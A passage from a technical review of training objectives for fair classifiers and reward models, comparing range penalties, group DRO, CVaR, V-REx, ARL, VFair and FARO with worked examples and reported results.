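Gupta and colleagues point out that λ has no simple relationship to the amount of fairness a developer gets, because the loss and the penalty may be on different scales. They also argue that the people affected often can't say what trade-off they want until they see what is possible. They therefore put both terms on the same scale and minimised

α · loss + (1 − α) · penalty,

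with α between 0 and 1. A second network, called a hypernetwork, learned to produce the classifier's settings for any α. The developer can then compare many trade-offs without training a new classifier for each one. GAP gave smaller accuracy gaps than CLA or ADV at every trade-off the researchers plotted, while overall accuracy declined only modestly.

Nakamoto, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease*, give each group its own penalty weight. Their classifier uses medical records to predict which patients will develop kidney failure. Its training loss is the ordinary summed loss plus

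Σ λ_g · n_g · (T_r − T_g).

T_g is the average predicted probability of kidney failure among patients in group g who developed it. T_r is the same average for a reference group, n_g is the size of group g, and λ_g is its weight.

This penalty uses the signed difference rather than its absolute value, so it keeps lowering the loss after the gap has closed and reversed. The researchers note that with extremely large weights, the model would assign a probability of 0 to everyone in the reference group and 1 to everyone in the other groups. It would then miss every patient in the reference group who needed treatment, and its predictions for the other groups would be useless.

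To avoid this, the researchers try many random sets of weights and score the resulting classifiers on patients they had kept out of training. The score, which should be as low as possible, is

α · U/U₀ + (1 − α) · (A₀ − A)/(A₀ − 0.5).

U is the remaining unfairness and A is accuracy. U₀ and A₀ are their values without a penalty. U counts only groups with a lower true positive rate than the reference group, so raising a group's rate above the reference group's does not lower U further.

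Suppose a penalty halves the unfairness but lowers accuracy from 90% to 88%. The unfairness term is 0.5 and the accuracy term is 0.02/0.4 = 0.05. Without a penalty, the terms are 1 and 0. The penalised classifier has the better score whenever α is above about 0.09, so even a developer who puts 90% of the weight on accuracy would accept losing two percentage points. α is easier to explain than λ, but it still has to be translated into gains and losses like these.

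The score doesn't rule out levelling down either, since lowering the reference group's true positive rate reduces U. In the kidney data, Nakamoto and colleagues report substantially better fairness for several racial and ethnic groups without an appreciable loss in overall fit. This is encouraging for penalties that cover several groups, but the classifier was a logistic regression on medical records, which has far fewer parameters than a neural network for text.

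A different approach tries to remove information about group membership from the classifier. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno, Perrot and colleagues, 2025) trains one network to predict a sensitive attribute such as gender, then trains the text classifier with a penalty on the statistical dependence between the two networks' internal vectors. The first network can learn from another dataset, so the classifier's training texts don't need group labels.

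Leteno and colleagues prove that, for the final predictions and the true attribute, their measure of dependence is equivalent to a sum of the gaps between each group and the whole population, weighted by group size. A group with 2% of the people therefore has little influence on the sum even if the classifier serves it very badly, whereas a range penalty based on averages would treat it like any other group. The training penalty uses internal vectors and a guessed attribute instead, so it only approximates this sum.

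They also cite a study by Atwood and colleagues on language models that classify texts according to written instructions. Asking such a model to be fair gave limited control, and adding a fairness penalty during training led to better trade-offs between fairness and performance.

### Does parity hold on new data?

The 2020 study measured its improvements on test reviews and requests, so memorising the training data doesn't fully explain them. But Patel and colleagues don't say whether the people in the test set also wrote some of the training texts. If they did, the classifier may have learned habits of particular writers, and the gap could be larger for new customers. Researchers could check this by putting all of each person's texts in either the training set or the test set.

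Choosing the λ with the smallest measured gap can also make parity look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries ten values, the true gap between two cohorts is five points for each, and each cohort has 2,000 validation reviews. At 66% accuracy, chance typically moves the measured gap by about 1.5 points. If the ten measurements were independent, the smallest would average only 2.7 points. The bias would be smaller in practice, because all ten classifiers would be tested on the same reviews and their measurements would be correlated. The developer still needs a third set of reviews, used neither for training nor for choosing λ, to measure the remaining gap.

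Leteno and colleagues caution that the test sets in most fairness research may not match the conditions in which people will use the systems. Such a mismatch is especially likely to break accuracy parity, which depends on the mix of labels in each cohort. The table shows a hypothetical classifier that has parity in its developer's tests.

| Cohort | Accuracy on five-star reviews | Accuracy on other reviews | Share with five stars | Overall accuracy |
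|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 82% | 80% | 90% |
| B | 95% | 82.5% | 60% | 90% |

If the businesses that cohort A reviews get worse and the cohort's share of five-star reviews falls to 60%, the classifier's accuracy for cohort A drops to 88%. This opens a two-point gap between the cohorts, even though neither the classifier nor the way anyone writes has changed. A classifier that was equally accurate in both cohorts at each star rating would not have this problem, but it could still lose parity if people began writing about new subjects or a speech recogniser started making different mistakes.

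## Other loss functions for uneven performance

Several alternatives to the range penalty existed when the 2020 study came out or appeared soon afterwards. They differ in what they minimise, and some don't require cohort labels. We can compare them using a hypothetical example in which four cohorts of equal size have the following losses.

| Cohort | Average loss | Harder half of its reviews | Easier half |
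|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, which is 0.6 here. The other loss functions change how much each example counts. The weights below average 1, so an example with a weight of 2 counts twice as much as in ordinary training.

### Objectives for known cohorts

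Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of the worst cohort,

max(L₁, …, L_K),

where L₁ to L_K are the cohorts' average losses. Researchers who work on fairness often call the same aim minimax fairness. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, from November 2019, the reason for it is uncertainty about future users. A developer may not know what share of future reviews each cohort will write. The worst possible mix consists only of reviews from the worst cohort, so preparing for every mix means minimising that cohort's loss.

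In the example, the group DRO objective is 0.9, which is cohort A's loss alone. Any reduction in A's loss would improve the objective, even if D's loss rose from 0.4 to 0.8. Group DRO never rewards levelling down, since raising D's loss alone can't lower the maximum, but it also doesn't penalize levelling down while D's loss stays below A's.

For two cohorts of equal size, the larger loss is the average plus half the difference, so group DRO, which minimizes the larger loss, is identical to the range penalty on average losses with λ = 0.5. With more cohorts the two differ, because the range penalty still includes the losses of cohorts between the highest and the lowest.

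After every step, a simplified version of its gradual training procedure multiplies each cohort's share of the weight by e^(ηL), where L is the cohort's loss and η sets how fast the shares change. It then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With η = 1 and equal shares at the start, A's share rises from 25% to 33% after one step and would reach 93% after ten if the losses stayed the same. The procedure adds less than 5% to the training time.

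Like the range penalty, group DRO has almost no effect once a network has memorised its training data. The 2019 researchers showed this with BERT on MultiNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictory pairs often contain words such as "never", so a classifier can learn to treat these words as a sign of contradiction. The researchers split the pairs into six groups, according to which of the three answers was correct and whether such words were present.

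| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO, full length | 82.0% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 82.8% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Stopping training early kept the network from memorising the pairs, and group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy by almost 12 points while lowering average accuracy by 1.4 points. Simply giving rare groups more weight produced a worst-group accuracy of 64.8% with the best settings the researchers found, which was lower than with ordinary training. The network seems to have fitted the rarest group so closely that it did worse on the others.

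For small groups, classifiers also tend to do worse on new data than on training data. The researchers therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. If C is 2, this adds 0.2 for a group of 100 and 0.02 for a group of 10,000. On photographs of birds, the change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

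Further experiments in the same paper suggest that group DRO still helps when the groups are imperfectly specified, so it may also help with implicit cohorts. But the MultiNLI groups were built around a single known shortcut. A classifier that performs poorly on a dialect may not rely on such a shortcut, so a gain of 12 points is probably too much to expect.

**Conditional value at risk** (CVaR) is a less extreme objective. It is the average loss of the worst-served share α of people, counting cohort by cohort, and equals the lowest value over all η of

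η + (1/α) · Σ cᵢ · (Lᵢ − η)₊,

where cᵢ is cohort i's share of the people and (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.5, it is the average of cohorts A and B, 0.75. With α = 1 it becomes ordinary training, and with α at or below 0.25 it becomes group DRO. Dentcheva and Tian, who call it average value-at-risk, mix it with the ordinary average so that every cohort keeps some weight. An equal mix with α = 0.5 would give A and B a weight of 1.5 and C and D a weight of 0.5.

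CVaR handles noisy estimates better than group DRO. If chance reverses which of groups A and B has the higher loss in one batch, CVaR keeps their weights the same as long as both stay in the worst half.

V-REx, from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), penalises the variance between cohorts. It minimises

Σ Lᵢ + β · Var(L₁, …, L_K),

where β is the weight of the penalty. With equal cohorts, an example in cohort i has a weight of 1 + 2β(Lᵢ − L̄)/K, where L̄ is the average of the cohort losses. The weight depends on the cohort's distance from the average, so it changes smoothly when two cohorts swap places. In the example, cohort D's weight turns negative when β exceeds 10.

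| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Range penalty on averages, λ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Group DRO | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, α = 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| V-REx, β = 5 | 1.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

V-REx was designed to prepare a classifier for kinds of data missing from its training set, and equal losses were a means to this. In one experiment, the classifier had to tell handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and each digit was coloured red or green. Of the green digits, 80% were 5 or higher in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% were in the test set. With ordinary training, the classifier learned to rely on colour and scored 17.1% on the test. Group DRO scored 22.3%, because colour was a useful clue in both training sets. V-REx scored 68.7%, close to the 75% that was the highest expected score for a classifier that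 ignored colour.

Relying on colour worked better in one training set than in the other, which made the losses unequal, so V-REx's penalty discouraged it. Accuracy on the training sets fell from 87.4% to 71.5%. Existing users would see this as levelling down, but relying less on colour helped on new data. The test overstates the method's benefit, however, because some of the results came from settings tuned on the test set. On four standard image benchmarks, V-REx and ordinary training scored about the same.

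Like the range penalty, V-REx can give a cohort extra weight just because its labels are unreliable. It could then push the classifier towards equally bad predictions for everyone.

### Objectives that need no cohorts

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, were concerned about a feedback loop. People whom a system serves badly stop using it, so they contribute less data, and the next version serves people like them even worse. The developer may not know who these people are. The proposed objective is

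C · √(average of (ℓ − η)₊²) + η,

where ℓ is the loss on one example, η is a threshold and C is a number that grows as the smallest group to be protected shrinks. With the best threshold, the result is an upper limit on the average loss of every group above that size.

In practice, the developer can choose the threshold η and minimise the average of (ℓ − η)₊². Examples with losses below η then get no weight, and the others get weight in proportion to their excess over η. With η at 0.6, the excess is 0.6 for the harder half of cohort A, 0.2 for the harder half of B and 0.3 for the harder half of C. C therefore gets more weight than B, although C's average loss is lower. CVaR over individual examples would instead give the same weight to every example above its threshold.

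In a simulation with two groups, ordinary training was at first similarly accurate for both. After 300 rounds of people leaving and joining, accuracy for the minority group collapsed in most runs. The new objective kept the minority group's accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested autocomplete systems, using tweets in African American English and standard American English. They trained ten simple language models, one for each pairing of the two objectives with five mixes of the dialects. A thousand paid workers each retyped ten tweets with one of the systems, rated it from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the answers to simulate how the user groups would change. For African American English, the median rating rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and the share of people who stayed rose from 70% to 85%. Both figures fell slightly for standard English.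 Because workers retyped assigned tweets, the ratings measure how well the systems completed a dialect and may not reflect what its speakers want.

The method handles wrong labels poorly, because a mislabelled review looks like a review from someone the classifier serves badly. It can also favour a group that does well on average but has a few very high losses, as with cohort C. Hashimoto and colleagues call it unsuitable for high-stakes uses such as loans and admissions, where the people it favours may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

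Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to avoid chasing isolated errors. Their method, ARL, was published a month after the range penalty. It trains a second model, the adversary, which looks at each example and its correct label and returns a number f between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

1 + n · f / Σf,

where n is the number of examples and the sum covers all of them. The adversary tries to raise the weighted loss while the classifier tries to lower it. A simple adversary can't single out one mislabelled review. It can raise f only for a region of similar examples, such as reviews with slang and five stars. Since every weight is at least 1 before rescaling, no example drops out.

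If the adversary returns 1 for cohort A and 0 for everyone else, the weights are 5 and 1, or 2.5 and 0.5 after rescaling.

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets of personal records, covering incomes, law-school students and criminal defendants. They measured performance by AUC, here the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The table shows the AUC for the worst-served group. Min-Diff is a penalty that narrows gaps between known groups. The figures for Hashimoto and colleagues' method use the threshold that gave the best overall AUC.

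| Dataset | Ordinary | Hashimoto | ARL | Min-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes (Adult) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 | 0.835 |
| Law-school students | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 | 0.805 |
| Defendants (COMPAS) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.645 |

ARL helped the worst-served group slightly on two datasets and hurt it on the third, COMPAS. Lahoti and colleagues suspect that COMPAS has unreliable labels, and they found that race was harder to predict there from the other data. ARL can't find a group if membership in it can't be predicted from the adversary's inputs. Min-Diff narrowed the gap in false positive rates, as intended, but on two of the three datasets it left the worst-served group worse off than ordinary training did.

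A developer with user vectors could give them to the adversary, which could then give more weight to regions of the vector space where the classifier performs poorly, without dividing people into fixed clusters. This seems a natural extension for text, but the 2020 experiments covered only tabular data.

### VFair

*Towards Harmless Rawlsian Fairness Regardless of Demographic Prior* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2024) tries to equalise the loss across every possible group, since the real groups are unknown. If the loss were the same on every example, it would be the same in every group, so the paper's method, VFair, minimises the standard deviation of the individual losses, σ, while trying not to raise the average loss, μ.

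They prove that the gap between any two groups' average losses is at most a constant times σ. In the proof, the constant is N · √(N(N − 1)/2), where N is the number of examples. For 1,000 examples it is about 707,000, so the bound has no practical use as a number, and the researchers acknowledge that it isn't tight. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a much better one. For two separate groups with shares p and q of the examples,

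gap ≤ σ · √(1/p + 1/q).

In the shared example, σ is 0.36, so the gap between two of the cohorts can't exceed 1.02. The largest actual gap is 0.5. For two groups that each contain 1% of the examples, the limit would be 5.1. A small spread of losses therefore limits the gap fairly tightly between large groups but only loosely between small ones.

Minimising the spread alone could make every prediction equally bad. To prevent this, each training step combines two gradients as

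λ · g + h,

where g is the gradient of the average loss and h is the gradient of its spread. Moving against a gradient lowers the quantity in question. VFair recalculates λ at each step as the larger of

1 − (g · h)/|g|² and μ/σ.

The first rule keeps the effort to narrow the spread from slowing progress on the average loss. Suppose g is (1, 0) and h is (−0.5, 1), so a step that narrows the spread would undo half the progress on the average loss. The rule gives λ = 1.5, and the combined gradient is (1, 1). A step with this gradient makes the same progress on the average loss as ordinary training, and also narrows the spread. This holds only for small steps on the training data, so it doesn't guarantee the same average loss at the end of training.

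The second rule prevents any example from having a negative weight. An example's weight is λ + (ℓ − μ)/σ, which becomes ℓ/σ when λ is μ/σ, so each example counts in proportion to its loss. Hashimoto and colleagues' squared objective gives the same relative weights when its threshold is zero.

| Objective | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashimoto, threshold 0.6 | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| ARL, adversary picks out cohort A | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
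| VFair, λ = μ/σ | 1.5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

Wang and colleagues tested VFair on regression, which predicts a number, and on classification. The next table shows regression results for two datasets with outcomes coded as 0 or 1. The errors are squared and multiplied by 100, and the gap is the difference in error between the worst-served and best-served groups.

| Dataset | Training | Average error | Worst group's error | Gap |
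|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | Ordinary | 12.88 | 19.75 | 7.33 |
| | ARL | 12.86 | 19.72 | 7.33 |
| | VFair | 12.95 | 19.08 | 6.63 |
| | Hashimoto | 24.85 | 24.98 | 0.14 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary | 23.08 | 24.49 | 2.50 |
| | ARL | 22.73 | 24.26 | 2.92 |
| | VFair | 23.15 | 23.83 | 0.93 |
| | Hashimoto | 24.97 | 25.05 | 0.12 |

Hashimoto and colleagues' method nearly eliminated the gap by predicting about 0.5 for everyone, which gives an error of 25 whatever the outcome. When outcomes are hard to predict, hedging like this is the safest way to avoid very high losses. The equivalent for star ratings is a useless classifier that gives every rating a probability of 20%, so its loss is 1.61 on every review and therefore equal across groups.

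On Law School, VFair narrowed the gap by 0.70, of which 0.67 came from lower error in the worst-served group. On COMPAS, more than half the narrowing came from the best-served group, whose error rose from 21.99 to 22.90. The average error hardly changed on either dataset, so "harmless" here means harmless on average, even though error rose for some groups.

The gains for classification were limited. The accuracy gap fell from 12.1 to 11.0 points on Law School, from 7.2 to 6.3 on COMPAS, and from 16.1 to 15.7 on Adult, but none of these changes was statistically significant. The exception was a large set of celebrity photographs, where accuracy in the worst group rose from 89.8% to 91.1%. The researchers suggest that more good solutions were available to the larger network used there.

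Wang and colleagues attribute the weak results to how accuracy is measured, since losses can become more even without changing any answers. For example, VFair cut the variance of prediction errors on the Law School dataset by 83% without significantly changing the accuracy gap. They conclude that improving parity in accuracy may require knowing the groups, which is discouraging for star ratings and voice commands. VFair also takes twice as long as ordinary training.

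### Comparisons with well-tuned ordinary training

A new method can look good because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the method they compare it with. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tried to correct this with a benchmark, NH-Fair. They used over 10,000 GPU-hours to search for good settings for ordinary training and 13 other methods on seven image datasets. Most of the datasets had two groups, defined by attributes such as gender, age or skin type.

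They sorted each method's results by how performance on each of the two groups changed compared with ordinary training. The table shows how many datasets had each outcome on test data for five of the methods.

| Method | Both groups gain | Only the worse-served group gains | Both lose | Only the better-served group gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FSCL | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
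| Resampling | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Group DRO | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| GapReg | 0 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Group DRO narrowed the accuracy gap on five of the seven datasets but improved the worst group's results on only two. GapReg, which penalizes differences between groups, is the closest of these methods to the range penalty. It didn't improve results for both groups on any dataset, and it made both groups' results worse on five. Many of the differences are small, and the researchers' main conclusion is that most fairness methods don't significantly outperform well-tuned ordinary training.

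RandAugment, which adds randomly altered copies of the training images, did best, although it wasn't designed for fairness. The nearest equivalent for text might be to add paraphrases or sentences rewritten in other dialects, but altering a sentence without changing its meaning is harder than rotating a photograph.

To get a "well-tuned" classifier, Tan and colleagues trained many ordinary classifiers with different settings, measured each one's accuracy for both groups, and chose the one closest to the best result seen for either group. The choice of optimiser, learning rate and pretrained network mattered most. A developer can do the same with implicit cohorts by training several ordinary classifiers and comparing their accuracy in each cohort on held-out reviews.

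Tan and colleagues also doubt that the datasets on which group DRO became known are a good guide to fairness. Many methods improved both accuracy and parity on the bird photographs, where the problem is that the classifier relies on the background, but few did so on photographs of people.

Two older text benchmarks found similar results. WILDS, published by Koh, Sagawa and colleagues in 2021, includes Amazon reviews grouped by author. It tests star-rating classifiers on new reviewers and reports accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. Group DRO did no better there than ordinary training. FairLex, published by Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues in 2022, covers legal texts from four jurisdictions. None of the methods tested consistently reduced the gaps between groups. Both benchmarks used language models that are now several generations old.

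### Language models and reward models

The same objectives apply when a developer adjusts a language model to people's preferences. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. If d is the preferred response's score minus the other's, the loss is usually log(1 + e^(−d)), which is 0.31 when d is 1 and 1.31 when d is −1. Another method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. In both cases, minimising the average loss favours the preferences of the people who supplied the most comparisons.

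Group Robust Preference Optimization, a method that Ramesh and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies group DRO to this problem. As *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) describes it, the method gives the language model a group label and minimises the largest loss of any group. The survey *RLHF* (2025) writes the objective as

max over w of Σ w_g · L_g, plus λ · KL,

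where L_g is the DPO loss in group g, the weights w_g add up to 1, and KL measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. *TPO* (2026) points out a limit of group DRO here. It prepares the model for a change in the mix of groups, but assumes that people within each group will keep asking the same things and preferring the same answers.

*Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) tested several strategies for narrowing gaps between groups in models that generate images or biographies. Minimising the largest loss was the only strategy that reduced the gaps systematically in both, though only partially for text. The improvement usually came with worse results for the best-served group, and the researchers describe it as a redistribution of errors.

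Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, limit the gap between groups of users instead. Their method, FARO, minimises the reward model's loss subject to

|qᵢ − qⱼ| ≤ τ for all groups i and j.

In one version, qᵢ is the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people in group i preferred, and τ is the largest gap allowed. The weight of the penalty rises during training while the gap exceeds τ, so the developer sets τ instead of guessing λ. To save computation, FARO compares every group with one reference group, so two groups that are each within 0.02 of the reference can still differ by 0.04.

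Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a set of comparisons that records the demographics of the people who made them. They then used the models to choose answers in BBQ, a test of social stereotypes. Some BBQ questions don't contain enough information for an answer, and the bias score measures how much the model relies on stereotypes.

| Model | Bias, original | Bias, FARO | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, FARO |
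|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 14.7 | 6.8 | 63.9% | 63.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 42.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 59.0% | 59.2% |

These results are only indirect evidence of how well a model serves different users. BBQ measures what a model assumes about the people in a question, while the constraint concerns the people who compared the responses. Choi and colleagues also compared FARO with the original language models, not with a reward model trained on the same data without the constraint, so some of the improvement could come from the preference training rather than the constraint.

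A developer can also leave the model unchanged and choose its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user's message. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) picks from an existing set of prompts to help the worst-served groups, which include people whose questions suggest low health or financial literacy. It uses a mixed strategy, which chooses among prompts at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose one prompt gives two groups losses of 0.2 and 0.6, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.2. Either prompt alone has a worst-group loss of 0.6, but using each half the time gives both groups an average loss of 0.4.

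Choosing the best of many prompts, like choosing λ, can exploit chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (November 2026) found that the apparent gain for the worst group on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, was within the range that chance would produce. On toxic comments in several languages, results for Amharic improved, but the worst-group figure hid this gain because a different group then had the lowest score. None of the four gains for particular groups carried over to either of two other models. The researchers recommend reporting the gain for the group that initially scored lowest alongside the new lowest group score.

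### Which objective to use

If the aim is to help the people a classifier serves worst, and every training example has a cohort label, group DRO is the most direct choice. Implicit cohorts meet this condition because clustering gives everyone a label. The developer needs to stop training before the network memorises the data, and should choose the stopping point by worst-cohort accuracy on held-out reviews. If the cohorts are small or several of them do badly, CVaR is safer because it doesn't rely entirely on one noisy estimate.

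A developer who needs equal performance across cohorts has to penalise the differences between them or, as FARO does, limit them. V-REx avoids the sudden changes in weight that the range penalty causes, and may also prepare a classifier for cohorts it hasn't seen. All of these methods can narrow the gap by lowering performance on the cohorts where the classifier does better, unless the developer also sets a minimum performance for each cohort.

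Without cohorts, the choice depends mainly on how reliable the labels are and what users see. Hashimoto and colleagues' method makes sense only where the labels are reliable and someone checks that the predictions haven't become uniform. ARL is a better choice when the badly served people share a trait that a simple model can detect, such as their vocabulary. VFair suits products that show a number or a probability and can't tolerate a higher average error. For plain right-or-wrong answers, VFair's own tests give little reason to prefer it to ordinary training.
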